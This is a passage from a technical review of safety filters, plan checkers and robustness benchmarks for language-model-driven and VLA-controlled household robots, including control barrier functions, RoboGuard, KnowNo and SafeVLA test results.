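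A VLA does not produce a plan for the decision gate to check. For a robot controlled by one, Kim and colleagues bypass the decision gate and rely on the action gate, with extra caution where the policy is uncertain. For example, a robot asked for a red cup near a glass vase would slow down around the vase. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this gives only limited protection against semantic mistakes, and that a check built on a foundation model may not be truly independent, since models from different developers can share training data. The pan, warehouse and cup examples are all hypothetical, so the experimental evidence has to come from separate systems that each implement part of the design.

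### How a control barrier function limits a movement

The action gate has the most developed theory, and many versions of it use a control barrier function (CBF). A CBF is a function h of the robot's state x that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For an arm near an obstacle, h can be the distance to the obstacle minus a margin. The filter accepts a command u only if

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

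where ḣ is the rate at which the command would change h, and α is a positive number called the gain. The closer the arm is to the edge of the safe set, the more slowly it may approach. While the condition holds, h can shrink no faster than h(0)e^(−αt), a quantity that keeps getting smaller but never reaches zero.

If the policy's command breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies it:

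minimize ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

This is a quadratic program, an optimization problem with a squared objective and linear constraints. Computers solve small ones fast enough to repeat the calculation at every control step.

Suppose the margin is 5 centimeters and the gain is 10 per second. When the arm is 8 centimeters from a stationary glass, h is 3 centimeters, so the arm may approach at no more than 10 × 0.03 = 0.3 meters per second. If the policy requests 0.5 meters per second toward the glass, the filter reduces the speed to 0.3. The filter does not change any sideways motion, because doing so would move the command further from the policy's request without making the arm safer. At 6 centimeters, the limit is 0.1 meters per second. At 10 centimeters or more, the filter leaves the request unchanged.

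Now suppose that perception places the glass 6 centimeters too far away. When the arm is really 8 centimeters from the glass, the filter uses a distance of 14 centimeters, so the limit rises to 0.9 meters per second and the request for 0.5 passes. When the arm touches the glass, the filter still uses a distance of 6 centimeters and permits an approach at 0.1 meters per second. The mathematical condition holds the whole time because it applies to the estimated position of the glass. An error of 4 centimeters would not have allowed contact because it is smaller than the margin.

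Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, measured the effect of such errors on a simulated arm by shifting the filter's estimate of an obstacle's position. The filter kept 92 percent of its reduction in collisions with a shift of 2.5 centimeters and 73 percent with a shift of 5 centimeters. The median error of their camera-based estimate was about 2.1 centimeters, so a typical error reduced protection only slightly.

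### AEGIS, from camera image to corrected action

A household robot has no ready-made list of obstacles and distances. *VLSA*, first posted in December 2025, presents a filter called AEGIS that produces this information from camera images and then applies a CBF to the output of an existing VLA, without retraining it. AEGIS works in five steps:

1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image, and names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as "red milk carton".
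2. A detector, a network that finds named objects in images, draws boxes around possible matches. AEGIS keeps the box with the highest confidence.
3. Depth measurements from two viewpoints turn that part of the scene into a cloud of points in space. The software removes points outside the work area and the 20 percent farthest from the cloud's center, then keeps the largest remaining cluster.
4. A geometric calculation finds the smallest ellipsoid that encloses those points. A second ellipsoid, with a fixed size, encloses the robot's hand.
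5. The CBF compares the two ellipsoids at every control step, and a quadratic program corrects the VLA's action if necessary.

In the last step, h is the gap between the ellipsoids. To calculate it, AEGIS places a plane against the hand's ellipsoid and measures the distance from the plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid. If the distance is positive, the plane separates the two ellipsoids. AEGIS keeps rotating the plane around the hand to find the largest distance, which equals the shortest distance between the two shapes. The gain is 10, as in the example with the glass. The correction takes about 0.36 milliseconds, less than 2 percent of each control cycle.

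### What the AEGIS theorem covers

Theorem 1 in *VLSA* guarantees that the robot's hand will not collide with the obstacle under three stated assumptions:

- The safety assessment is accurate, so AEGIS has identified the right obstacle and its location.
- The cleanup of the point cloud is precise.
- The representation of the obstacle is complete, so that the two ellipsoids fully enclose the obstacle and the hand.

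The proof also assumes that the ellipsoids are apart at the start and that the quadratic program enforces the CBF condition at every moment. The second assumption holds only if a suitable command always exists and the robot moves as commanded.

The gap h starts positive. By Nagumo's theorem, which gives conditions for a system to stay within a region, the CBF condition keeps h from falling below zero. The ellipsoids therefore never overlap, so neither do the hand and the obstacle inside them.

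| Part of AEGIS | Method | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the obstacle | Vision-language model | Tests |
| Locating it in the image | Learned detector | Tests |
| Enclosing it | Geometric calculation | Exact for the points it receives, which may miss part of the object |
| Correcting the action | CBF and quadratic program | Proof, under the conditions above |

AEGIS's cleanup step can break the theorem's third assumption. If the 20 percent of points that the software discards include the neck of a bottle, the ellipsoid may not enclose the whole bottle. In the simulated tests in *VLSA*, the arm still hit something in more than a fifth of episodes. The paper lists overly aggressive cleanup as one cause, along with naming the wrong obstacle, locating it inaccurately, and contact with parts of the arm that the theorem does not cover.

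*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) presents a later CBF filter. According to Agarwal and Raghunathan, it derives its constraints from the VLA's own attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of an image influences the output. The filter therefore depends on the policy it supervises for hazard information, a dependence that external safety modules are meant to avoid.

### Guarding the whole arm and whatever it holds

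A robot reaching over a table can keep its hand clear of a glass but still knock it over with its forearm. Agarwal and Raghunathan extended AEGIS with five ellipsoids that cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, each with its own constraint in the quadratic program. In simulations with stationary obstacles, this lowered the share of episodes with a displaced obstacle from 31.3 to 25.2 percent. The ellipsoids did not cover the elbow or upper arm.

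When Agarwal and Raghunathan gave the filter exact information about the obstacle's shape and motion, the obstacle still moved in 14.4 percent of episodes, so better perception alone would not have prevented every collision. Their proof assumes a fixed obstacle, exact measurements, a safe start and continuous control. The real filter estimates the obstacle from images, holds each command until the next control step, and only approximates how the arm's links will move. If no command satisfies all the constraints, it carries out the policy's original action. For these reasons, Agarwal and Raghunathan describe the reduction in collisions as a measured result rather than a guarantee.

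*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to identify one critical obstacle. The system marks every occupied cell in a three-dimensional grid and solves Poisson's equation over the free space. The solution is zero at obstacle surfaces and positive between them, as a CBF requires. The filter checks points spread over the arm's surface and enlarges the obstacles by the spacing between those points, so the guarantee also covers the gaps. The guarantee depends on a map that never underestimates the size of an obstacle.

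A robot's shape also changes when it picks something up. WBAG, a filter that Zhen, Jo and colleagues (2026) present in a paper of the same name, adds the held object to the protected shape once the gripper has closed on it. WBAG then has to combine the clearances of many parts, h₁, h₂ and so on, into one number for each obstacle. It uses a soft minimum:

H = −(1/β) log(e^(−βh₁) + e^(−βh₂) + …)

Here β controls how closely H follows the smallest clearance. If β is 100 per meter, clearances of 3 centimeters for the hand and 4 centimeters for the held object give an H of about 2.7 centimeters. H never exceeds the smallest clearance, so keeping H positive keeps every part clear.

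Zhen and colleagues prove that the robot stays in its safe set while its hand is empty and while it holds an object, but the proof does not cover the moment of grasping. Suppose a saucepan's handle is 1 centimeter from a vase. The robot can be in its safe set while it reaches for the pan, but when the gripper closes, the handle becomes part of the protected shape, which is then too close to the vase.

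Wilkinson and colleagues face another form of the same difficulty. Their proof for held objects assumes that the object starts clear of its surroundings, but an object about to be lifted is resting on something. In that case, the CBF condition pushes the robot toward the safe set but does not guarantee that it was ever inside. Protecting held objects still raised the share of collision-free episodes in simulated tests from 76.7 to 91.2 percent.

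All these filters must also allow the contacts the task requires, or the robot could never pick anything up. WBAG does not count the target, its destination or its supporting surface as obstacles. *VLPSA*'s system removes the target and the place where it belongs from its map. Even a purely physical filter therefore depends on a correct understanding of the task.

### Checking plans against written rules

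Some semantic hazards concern what the robot sets out to do, so a check has to examine the plan. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes one such check, RoboGuard, which supervises robots whose plans come from a language model. Before the robot starts work, its designers give RoboGuard a description of the robot's abilities and a few general rules. The three rules used in the experiments were to respect privacy, not physically harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas.

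General rules are too vague to check automatically. While the robot is working, a second language model applies each rule to the robot's current map, which lists objects, areas and the connections between them. This model reasons through the rules one by one and writes specific constraints in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. For an office with a person and a doorway, it might produce:

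- G ¬goto(person_1): the robot must never go to this person.
- G (goto(doorway_1) → F ¬goto(doorway_1)): whenever the robot goes to the doorway, it must later leave.

G means "always", F means "eventually" and ¬ means "not". RoboGuard joins the constraints into one formula and converts it into an automaton, a diagram of states with arrows for the robot's possible actions. It follows the proposed plan through the automaton step by step. The robot may carry out a plan that ends in an accepted state, such as going through the doorway to a desk. A plan that ends in the doorway does not reach an accepted state, so RoboGuard rejects it and uses the safety constraints to specify the robot's behavior instead.

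The output is guaranteed to satisfy the formal constraints, whatever the planner proposes. The proof does not show that the second model wrote the right constraints. To protect the constraint-writing step, RoboGuard keeps users' requests separate from the rules, so a request cannot easily change what counts as safe.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard against deliberate attempts to misuse a robot, such as making it block an emergency exit. In simulated buildings and outdoor areas, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92 percent to below 2.5 percent, and the robot still completed all its harmless tasks. When attackers exploited full access to the guardrail's internal state, the share was 5.2 percent. In a smaller trial with a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard blocked every harmful plan. These trials tested resistance to misuse, so they are weaker evidence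 about ordinary household accidents, such as a pan left on a wooden table.

The weak point was writing the constraints. In a separate comparison, the robot carried out 4.3 percent of unsafe plans when the second model reasoned step by step before writing the constraints, and 12.8 percent when it did not. The logical check was the same in both cases, so the extra failures came from missing or mistaken constraints.

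RoboGuard also needs an accurate, current map. In one trial, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard added the constraint against going to a person only after the robot detected one. Until the robot recognizes a person, only a fast physical check can protect them.

### Turning semantic rules into limits on motion

A rule such as "never go to this person" is too broad, because it would also stop the robot from bringing that person a glass of water. Ravichandran and colleagues note that temporal logic may be unsuitable where safety depends on continuous motion. Brunke and colleagues address this by translating semantic rules into limits on where and how the robot's hand moves.

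Suppose the language model outputs the rule that a cup of water must not pass above a laptop. The system copies the laptop's measured points upward to a height beyond the robot's reach, then fits a smooth, box-like shape around both sets of points. A CBF keeps the robot's hand outside this shape, as it would with a solid obstacle. The system can translate 12 spatial relationships this way, including "under" and "around".

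A caution rule changes how quickly the robot's hand may approach a boundary. In one demonstration, Brunke and colleagues limited the approach rate to h² for normal movement and h²/4 for cautious movement, so a cautious robot could approach only a quarter as fast at the same distance from the boundary.

The proof that the robot stays in its safe set does not cover the rule for keeping a cup upright. Brunke and colleagues add this rule to the quadratic program as a penalty, because an additional hard constraint could leave the program without a solution. The filter can therefore tilt the cup to satisfy a different constraint. In one test, the rule reduced the hand's median rotation speed by about 75 percent.

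Brunke and colleagues had people steer a real robot arm by remote control, and compared the complete filter with one that enforced only geometric limits. When the arm carried a cup of water near a laptop and books, the geometric filter allowed violations 42 percent of the time. The complete filter allowed none in its 40 recorded movements. These figures cover only violations of the rules given to the filter.

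A separate test compared the language model's constraints with a set of more than 50 correct ones. When the model answered one question about each pair of objects, it found 99 percent of the correct constraints, but only 60 percent of its proposals were correct, and the rest were unnecessary. When it had to list every constraint at once, it found 78 percent, and only 29 percent of its proposals were correct. The 99 percent is probably optimistic, because Brunke and colleagues adjusted their question until the model did well enough on the same set.

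In a small study, people steering the arm to move bottles completed 132 transfers per hour with the filter and 120 without it, so extra constraints do not always slow people down. The participants broke constraints 5 percent of the time without the filter and never with it.

### Asking what a person means

If a kitchen counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one, a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" could plausibly choose either, and microwaving the metal one is dangerous. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that has the robot ask only when more than one reading of an instruction remains plausible, so that its owner doesn't tire of answering questions.

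KnowNo has a language model write up to four possible next steps, labeled A to D, and adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then assigns each option a confidence score. These scores are often wrong, so KnowNo uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to turn them into a set of options. The set contains the correct option with at least a chosen probability, 1 − ε.

The adjustment uses practice cases in which people have marked the correct option. For each case, KnowNo calculates a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option, so a high score means the model had little confidence in it. With N cases, KnowNo sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as q. The set for a new instruction contains every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q.

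Suppose there are nine practice cases and the owner accepts an error rate of 20 percent. The model's confidence in the correct option was 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. Each case's score is one minus that confidence, so the scores run from 0.05 to 0.90. The required position is (9 + 1) × (1 − 0.2) = 8. The eighth-smallest score is 0.70, so the confidence threshold is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

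- For "place the bowl in the microwave", the model assigns 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one. Both reach the threshold, so the robot asks which bowl the person means.
- For "place the plastic bowl in the microwave", the model assigns 0.92 to the plastic bowl and 0.04 to the metal one. Only one option remains, so the robot goes ahead.

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new case comes from the same source as the nine practice cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least an 8 in 10 chance of being no higher than the eighth practice score, in which case the set contains the correct option. This holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate, but a poor model leaves more options in the set, so the robot asks more often. In one kitchen experiment with a target of 85 percent, two language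 models both met the target, but the robot asked a question in 67 percent of cases with one and 86 percent with the other.

Household tasks often take several steps, and each step affects what the robot faces next. Ren and colleagues therefore score a whole sequence by the model's lowest confidence in the correct choice at any step. If its confidence was 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 over three steps, the sequence scores 0.4. They prove that this scoring extends the guarantee to the full task.

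The proofs assume that new cases resemble the practice cases, that people answer the robot's questions correctly, that the text given to the model describes the relevant objects, and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. The last assumption often failed in kitchen trials with a real robot. KnowNo produced a correct plan in 87 percent of trials, but the robot completed the task in only 76 percent. A version that never asked questions produced a correct plan in 62 percent.

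The guarantee's usefulness also depends on the chosen error rate. A target of 85 percent success allows a wrong plan for about one instruction in seven, which may be acceptable when the robot is sorting groceries but not when a mistake could start a fire. A stricter target makes the robot ask for help more often. In a food-sorting experiment, the robot needed help in 92 percent of trials even with a target of 75 percent. The guarantee also defines the correct option as the one the person would choose, so it still holds if someone knowingly picks the metal bowl. A separate semantic check would have to stop the robot from putting that bowl in the microwave.

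Later work tries to reduce the burden that a robot's questions place on people. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the planning model further so that conformal prediction leaves fewer options open, and reports substantially fewer requests for help. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) focuses on how a robot words its questions when searching for an object. The method uses visible features, such as color, to find questions that narrow the possibilities quickly and are easy for people to answer. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), the robot scores how well the predicted outcome of each possible behavior matches the instruction. If the instruction is ambiguous, a language model writes one question listing the available options.

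*CLARA* (2026) found that large vision-language models tend to overestimate how well they understand vague commands, and often produce results quite different from what the person wanted. A robot therefore cannot rely on the model alone to decide when to ask for clarification. Targeted questions made the results more consistent and closer to users' intentions, but the system has not yet run on a robot in a real home.

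## What happens when the surroundings or the task change?

Researchers have tested both designs outside the conditions they were built for, but they changed different things for each. They tested learned policies with new colors, lighting, rooms and wording, and the best-documented modular filter with new obstacles. The trained networks stayed fixed during each test, so the robot could not adapt.

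### New colors, lighting and materials

Zhang and colleagues tested SafeVLA, the policy trained with a budget for violations, in simulated houses after changing how they looked. One test randomized the colors of the floors, walls, doors, windows and ceilings. Another raised or lowered the brightness by up to half and gave the light a random hue. A third changed the materials of the furniture and other objects, including the object the robot had to find, and a fourth combined all of these changes. None of the tests moved the furniture or added a new kind of hazard.

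Each cell below gives the task success rate, followed by the average cost per episode.

| Condition | Finding an object | Picking one up | Fetching from another room |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 86.5%, 1.85 | 92.8%, 0.37 | 63.7%, 8.98 |
| Colors | 80.4%, 3.10 | 90.2%, 1.82 | 60.2%, 15.34 |
| Lighting | 83.3%, 2.49 | 92.8%, 0.69 | 60.5%, 8.52 |
| Materials | 83.9%, 2.98 | 91.6%, 0.64 | 65.3%, 8.24 |
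| All combined | 81.7%, 3.21 | 90.3%, 0.41 | 58.9%, 12.50 |

When the robot had to find an object, its success rate fell by only about 4 points on average, but its safety cost rose by 1.09, or 59 percent. The cost exceeded the training limit of about 2.3 in all four altered conditions, because that limit applied only to the average cost under the training conditions. The robot was still much safer than one trained with FLaRe, which trains only for task success and had a cost of 12.4 in unaltered houses.

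Some of the differences between conditions are probably noise. New colors alone raised the average cost of picking up an object to 1.82, while new colors, lighting and materials together gave only 0.41. The added changes in lighting and materials are unlikely to have made the robot safer. Each average comes from roughly 170 to 200 tasks, so a few bad episodes can change it a lot.

The first preprint, which reported the robot cost and the object cost separately, gave a more favorable picture. When the robot had to find an object, the robot cost rose from 1.70 by an average of 0.99 and the object cost from 0.16 by 0.10, which matches the published total. For picking up an object, however, Zhang and colleagues compared the altered conditions with a starting cost of 1.20, although their main results gave 0.37, so the cost appeared to fall by 0.31. The published version uses 0.37, and the same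 test results now show a rise of 0.52, which more than doubles the cost. Zhang and colleagues still write that the cost fell in the combined test, but by their own figures it rose slightly.

The starting cost for fetching is also uncertain. The published paper gives 8.08 in its main results and 8.98 in the tests of altered appearance. With the lower figure, the average rise would be 3.1 instead of 2.2. In the preprint's breakdown, the gap comes from the object cost, which is 0.154 in one place and 1.054 in another. The altered houses made the robot disturb objects more than six times as much if 0.154 is right, but made almost no difference if 1.054 is. Tayal and Nambi also give 8.98 for SafeVLA on this task, which supports 1.054.

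### Does ShieldVLA hold up better?

Tayal and Nambi ran similar tests on SafeVLA and on ShieldVLA, which uses a learned critic to guide training. For the wheeled robot's task, they changed the main color of the obstacle or scene to purple, teal or dark green. They made similar color changes in the houses, and also made the lighting dim or warm. They ran 200 episodes for each variant. The success rates below count only episodes without a violation, so they are lower than those Zhang and colleagues report.

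| Task | Method | No change | Colors | Lighting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot in a cluttered room | SafeVLA | 34%, 14.6 | 29%, 22.6 | 30%, 22.7 | 30%, 22.7 |
| | ShieldVLA | 54%, 6.9 | 51%, 7.8 | 59%, 5.7 | 51%, 10.7 |
| Navigation in a house | SafeVLA | 59%, 1.82 | 54%, 3.42 | 59%, 2.33 | 56%, 3.27 |
| | ShieldVLA | 68%, 1.44 | 70%, 1.17 | 64%, 0.91 | 70%, 0.77 |
| Fetching in a house | SafeVLA | 34%, 8.98 | 31%, 15.1 | 32%, 8.33 | 30%, 12.66 |
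| | ShieldVLA | 49%, 5.50 | 45%, 6.20 | 45%, 6.33 | 45%, 7.18 |

An appendix to the paper describes the last condition as an average over the five separate variants. That cannot be right for the wheeled robot, because ShieldVLA's cost of 10.7 is higher than its cost with new colors or new lighting alone. The numbers fit the main text, which describes the condition as changing colors and lighting together.

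ShieldVLA had a lower cost than SafeVLA in every condition. With both changes, the wheeled robot's cost rose by about 55 percent under each method, from 14.6 to 22.7 under SafeVLA and from 6.9 to 10.7 under ShieldVLA, so ShieldVLA was proportionally just as sensitive to this combination of changes. A person in the room would still be better off with ShieldVLA, whose cost advantage grew from 7.7 to 12.0.

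ShieldVLA held up better than SafeVLA on the other tasks. Its cost for fetching rose by 31 percent with both changes, compared with 41 percent for SafeVLA. In house navigation, SafeVLA's cost rose by 80 percent and ShieldVLA's fell by 47 percent. SafeVLA's sensitivity to color is the best-supported result here because its navigation costs in this table are close to those in Zhang and colleagues' own tests.

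Tayal and Nambi explain ShieldVLA's results through its critic. They argue that when the images look unfamiliar, the critic's estimates become more cautious, the gate switches to safety earlier, and the policy moves toward recovery.

This cannot explain the test results if the robot ran as the paper describes. The finished robot runs without the critic or its gate, so the critic could have rated every purple obstacle as dangerous without changing how the robot moved. The new colors and lighting never appeared in training either, so the critic could not have made the policy cautious about them. The explanation also predicts lower costs whenever the images are unfamiliar, but ShieldVLA's cost rose in all three altered fetching conditions and in two of the three for the wheeled robot.

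Other explanations fit the facts better. Training with the gate may have taught the policy to keep a wider distance from obstacles, and it may continue to do so when colors change. The navigation cost also varied by about 0.23 between training runs, and Tayal and Nambi report no such spread for the altered conditions, so chance may have contributed. The rate of safe success stayed between 64 and 70 percent, so the robot did not become safer by standing still. Repeating the tests with several separately trained policies would show how much of the fall in cost was due to chance. Running the critic on the altered images would show whether its estimates become more cautious.

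### Unfamiliar rooms and requests

Zhang and colleagues also tested SafeVLA in 81 types of scene, including shops, public buildings and hospitals. The robot found its object in 39 percent of episodes, with an average cost of 1.0. FLaRe succeeded in 37 percent, but with a cost of 10.5. SafeVLA's cost was highest in shops, at 2.3, and lowest in a group of scenes that included hospitals and kitchens, at 0.4. Easier rooms explain little of its advantage, because FLaRe's cost was only slightly lower than in the usual test houses. SafeVLA still avoided contact, even though it found objects much less often than in those houses.

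Changes in wording had a less regular effect:

| Instruction for finding an object | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.5% | 1.85 |
| Synonyms | 74.9% | 2.51 |
| Different sentence structure | 82.9% | 3.96 |
| Changed order | 19.5% | 1.29 |
| Garbled text | 29.6% | 2.55 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that SafeVLA's cost stays low even when the robot misunderstands. That is true in comparison with FLaRe, whose cost rose from 12.4 to 41.5 when the instructions used synonyms. But changing the sentence structure more than doubled SafeVLA's cost, while the robot remained almost as successful. This would be hard to notice in a home, because the robot would still bring people what they asked for.

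In the most extreme test, which used new goals and unfamiliar instructions, almost every attempt failed. SafeVLA's safety cost was 2.2, compared with 14.6 for the policy it was trained from and 71.7 for FLaRe, which kept colliding with things. SafeVLA usually explored for a while and then largely stopped moving, which is a good response when the gripper is empty but a worse one when it is holding a hot pan.

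### A modular filter among new obstacles

The closest counterpart for a modular design is the test of AEGIS, the filter that finds one obstacle in camera images and keeps the robot's hand away from it. *VLSA* introduces the SafeLIBERO benchmark for this test, building on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks in which the arm rarely has anything to avoid. SafeLIBERO adds an everyday object to 16 of these tasks, either close to the target or directly in the arm's path, which gives 32 scenarios. Each scenario runs 50 times with objects in random positions, for 1,600 episodes in total.

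The robot's policy was π0.5, a VLA already trained on LIBERO, so the obstacles were an environment shift. The AEGIS filter raised the share of collision-free episodes from 17.1 to 68.9 percent. Task success also rose, from 57.8 to 67.5 percent, partly because the unfiltered arm often knocked over an obstacle that then hid the target. With AEGIS, 77.9 percent of episodes were collision-free when the hand could move but not turn. The rate was lowest, at 59.8 percent, on the longest tasks.

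Collisions still occurred in almost a third of episodes. *VLSA* attributes most of these to perception errors, such as naming the wrong object, and others to parts of the arm that the filter does not cover. In one episode that the paper tracks step by step, the calculated gap between hand and obstacle stayed positive, so the control calculation worked as intended in that case.

The paper does not break down the collisions by cause. Perception errors may not explain all of them, since Agarwal and Raghunathan's later filter did not prevent every collision even when given exact information about the obstacle.

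A new obstacle affects the parts of AEGIS differently. The control calculation uses no training data and treats a vase as another set of points. The vision-language model and the detector have to recognize the unfamiliar object. Both were trained on broad collections of images, which helps with household items. The benchmark also makes recognition easier, because AEGIS has the vision-language model choose the obstacle's name from a prepared list where possible. No such list exists for a family's kitchen.

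SafeLIBERO varies the obstacles and their positions, not the colors or lighting. Lighting could matter because AEGIS searches for obstacles with descriptions such as "red milk carton", and a carton may not look red under a colored lamp. AEGIS also ran on a real robot arm, in two tasks with two arrangements of obstacles each. It avoided obstacles that the unfiltered policy hit, but the evidence is a video without success rates.

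### Learning avoidance from safe demonstrations

AEGIS protects a policy that never learned to avoid obstacles. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a policy can learn avoidance from good examples, with no penalty for violations and no safety filter. They generated collision-free demonstrations with a motion planner, had people screen them, and trained eight VLAs on the 19,664 that remained, which covered 40 tasks.

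The physical tests consist of 60 tasks in four groups, each with three levels of difficulty. The training demonstrations cover the first two levels, and the third introduces something new. Any violation ends the episode and counts as a failure. The table gives success rates at the easiest and hardest levels for three of the stronger models.

| Group | New at the hardest level | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 | OpenVLA-OFT |
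|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping an object by a safe part | Unfamiliar object angles | 78.7% → 35.3% | 64.7% → 19.3% | 50.0% → 1.3% |
| Working with a simulated person | Reworded instructions | 84.7% → 83.3% | 74.7% → 73.3% | 68.0% → 68.7% |
| Avoiding clutter on a table | Obstacles with new shapes | 58.0% → 56.7% | 55.3% → 52.7% | 65.3% → 40.0% |
| Avoiding a hand that holds something | New objects and hand postures | 55.3% → 51.3% | 50.7% → 50.0% | 61.3% → 42.7% |

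Cui and colleagues report that several models fail almost completely at the hardest level. Among these three models, this happens only in grasping. New wording and new obstacles lowered the scores of π0.5 and GR00T N1.6 by only a few points. A familiar detour may be enough to avoid a new obstacle, but an object at a new angle requires a grasp that the robot has never made.

π0.5 also seems to have learned to respond to obstacles, not just to repeat the curved paths in its demonstrations. When Cui and colleagues removed all the obstacles, a situation absent from its training, it moved straight to the target.

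A further experiment changed one feature of the cluttered table at a time and recorded how often π0.5 collided with something:

| Change | Success | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 2.7% |
| Different background scene | 60.0% | 2.0% |
| Image noise | 58.0% | 3.3% |
| Unfamiliar objects | 56.7% | 3.3% |
| Different camera angle | 60.7% | 4.7% |
| Different starting position of the arm | 60.3% | 4.7% |
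| Different layout of objects | 56.3% | 6.3% |

Rearranging the objects more than doubled the collision rate, while the success rate fell by less than 2 percentage points. The percentages are consistent with 300 episodes per condition, which would mean an increase from 8 collisions to 19, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Like SafeVLA's results, this pattern shows that safety can get noticeably worse before success does after a change.

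In the hardest tests with a hand in the way, ten times as many demonstrations per task helped π0.5 a little, lowering its collision rate from 12.7 to 10.0 percent and raising its success rate from 48.9 to 51.3 percent. The motion planner, which received exact positions, succeeded in 87 percent of attempts and had no collisions. Perfect information is not available in a home, but the comparison shows how much room for improvement remains.

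Collisions were not the main reason for failure. In those tests, about 39 percent of π0.5's attempts failed without a collision. Across the benchmark, robots often hesitated, moved back and forth until time ran out, or picked up the wrong object without touching anything else.

### Finishing a task and finishing it safely

The usual benchmarks conceal many violations even when nothing has changed. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, measured this by recording robots on existing tasks and checking their movements afterwards. They left the tasks and the definition of success alone. Their eight checks cover:

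- Contact between the arm and furniture, limited to 200 newtons
- Contact between a held object and furniture
- The strongest contact of any kind
- Movement of other objects by more than 5 millimeters
- Tilting a carried object by more than 15 degrees
- A held object slipping down by more than 2 centimeters
- Excessive torque in a joint
- The arm touching itself

A check applies only in tasks where it makes sense. For example, putting a bottle into a wine rack requires tilting it, so the tilt limit does not apply in that task.

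Fan and colleagues also measure how serious the worst violation was, on a scale from 0 at the limit to 1 at a point they consider severe. For contact, 1 corresponds to 400 newtons:

severity = min(1, (force − 200) / 200)

A contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005, one of 300 newtons scores 0.5, and one of 500 newtons scores 1, whereas each would add one to a simple count of violations.

On LIBERO, 15 of the 18 policies completed more than 90 percent of their tasks, but each of these broke at least one rule in 18 to 28 percent of episodes. The safest, VLA-Adapter, had a success rate of 97.6 percent and still broke a rule in 18 percent of episodes. Its average severity was 0.104 over all episodes, or about 0.58 over the unsafe ones, so many of its violations were more than slight nudges. On RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, 38 to 56 percent of each policy's successful attempts included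 a violation.

More capable policies were not always safer. GR00T N1.7's success rate on LIBERO tasks was 24.8 percentage points higher than that of the older OpenVLA-7B, but 72.0 percent of its episodes were free of violations, compared with 77.4 percent for OpenVLA-7B. When Fan and colleagues used their safety labels to train π0.5 to prefer safer behavior, the share of safe episodes in one group of tasks rose from 85.0 to 90.8 percent.

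The limits are partly a matter of judgment. For example, moving a neighboring cup by 6 millimeters counts as a violation, though most households would not mind. The checks also leave out people, heat and actual spills. They are still useful in tests of changed conditions, because a robot's success rate can remain stable even if the robot was unsafe to begin with.

### Semantic hazards and danger scores

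Collisions, tilts and contact forces are physical hazards. Cui and colleagues also tested whether models recognize semantic hazards. No robot moves in this test. Instead, a model receives a picture and an instruction and decides whether the action would be safe. The table gives the share of dangerous instructions that each of two models built for robots refused.

| Type of instruction | RoboBrain 2.0 | RynnBrain-CoP |
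|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 80% | 56% |
| Leads to a physical hazard | 40% | 72% |
| Contains a subtle trap | 20% | 36% |

Both models missed most of the subtle traps. Cui and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning is essential, because RynnBrain-CoP uses it and did better at the two harder levels. But the two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot establish this. Each level also has only five tasks, with ten answers per task, so RoboBrain 2.0's 20 percent could mean that it recognized one hazard every time and missed the other four.

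A refusal does not prove that a model detected the hazard, either. The refusal rate covers only dangerous instructions, so a model that refused everything would score 100 percent. A stricter test would use pairs of scenes that differ only in the hazard, such as a metal bowl and a plastic one in front of the same microwave. A model that detects the hazard should refuse the instruction when the bowl is metal and follow it when the bowl is plastic.

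The same doubt applies to the danger scores that supervise ShieldVLA's critic. Tayal and Nambi compared two sizes of the vision-language model that produces them. On the wheeled robot's images, the smaller model gave the same score to every question about a picture, whether it concerned the distance to an obstacle, the direction of travel or the room left for turning, so the scores could not separate one hazard from another. For images taken shortly before contact, the smaller model did no better than chance at ranking dangerous above safe.

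Yet a policy trained with the smaller model did almost as well as one trained with the larger model. Its cost was 7.6, compared with 6.9, and its rate of safe success was 56 percent, compared with 54 percent. When colors and lighting both changed, the cost rose by 57 percent to 11.9 for the policy trained with the smaller model and by 55 percent to 10.7 for the other. Most of ShieldVLA's advantage over SafeVLA on this task therefore seems not to depend on scores that identify particular hazards. The ranking test used only 160 images, chosen to include difficult cases, so the smaller model may separate easier ones better.

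In the household scenes, both models' scores correlated only weakly with the cost of the episode (0.27 for the larger model and 0.09 for the smaller). A score that mainly tracked clutter could produce a correlation like this, since robots bump into more things in crowded rooms. Such a score would rate a messy desk as more dangerous than a tidy counter with a hot pan. That error would do little harm in rooms like those used for training, but the score could fail badly where the danger looks different.

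### Comparing the two designs

None of these experiments tests a learned component and a modular one under the same change. Tayal and Nambi came close, since their main results include the VisionCBF filter, but they left it out of the tests with new colors and lighting.

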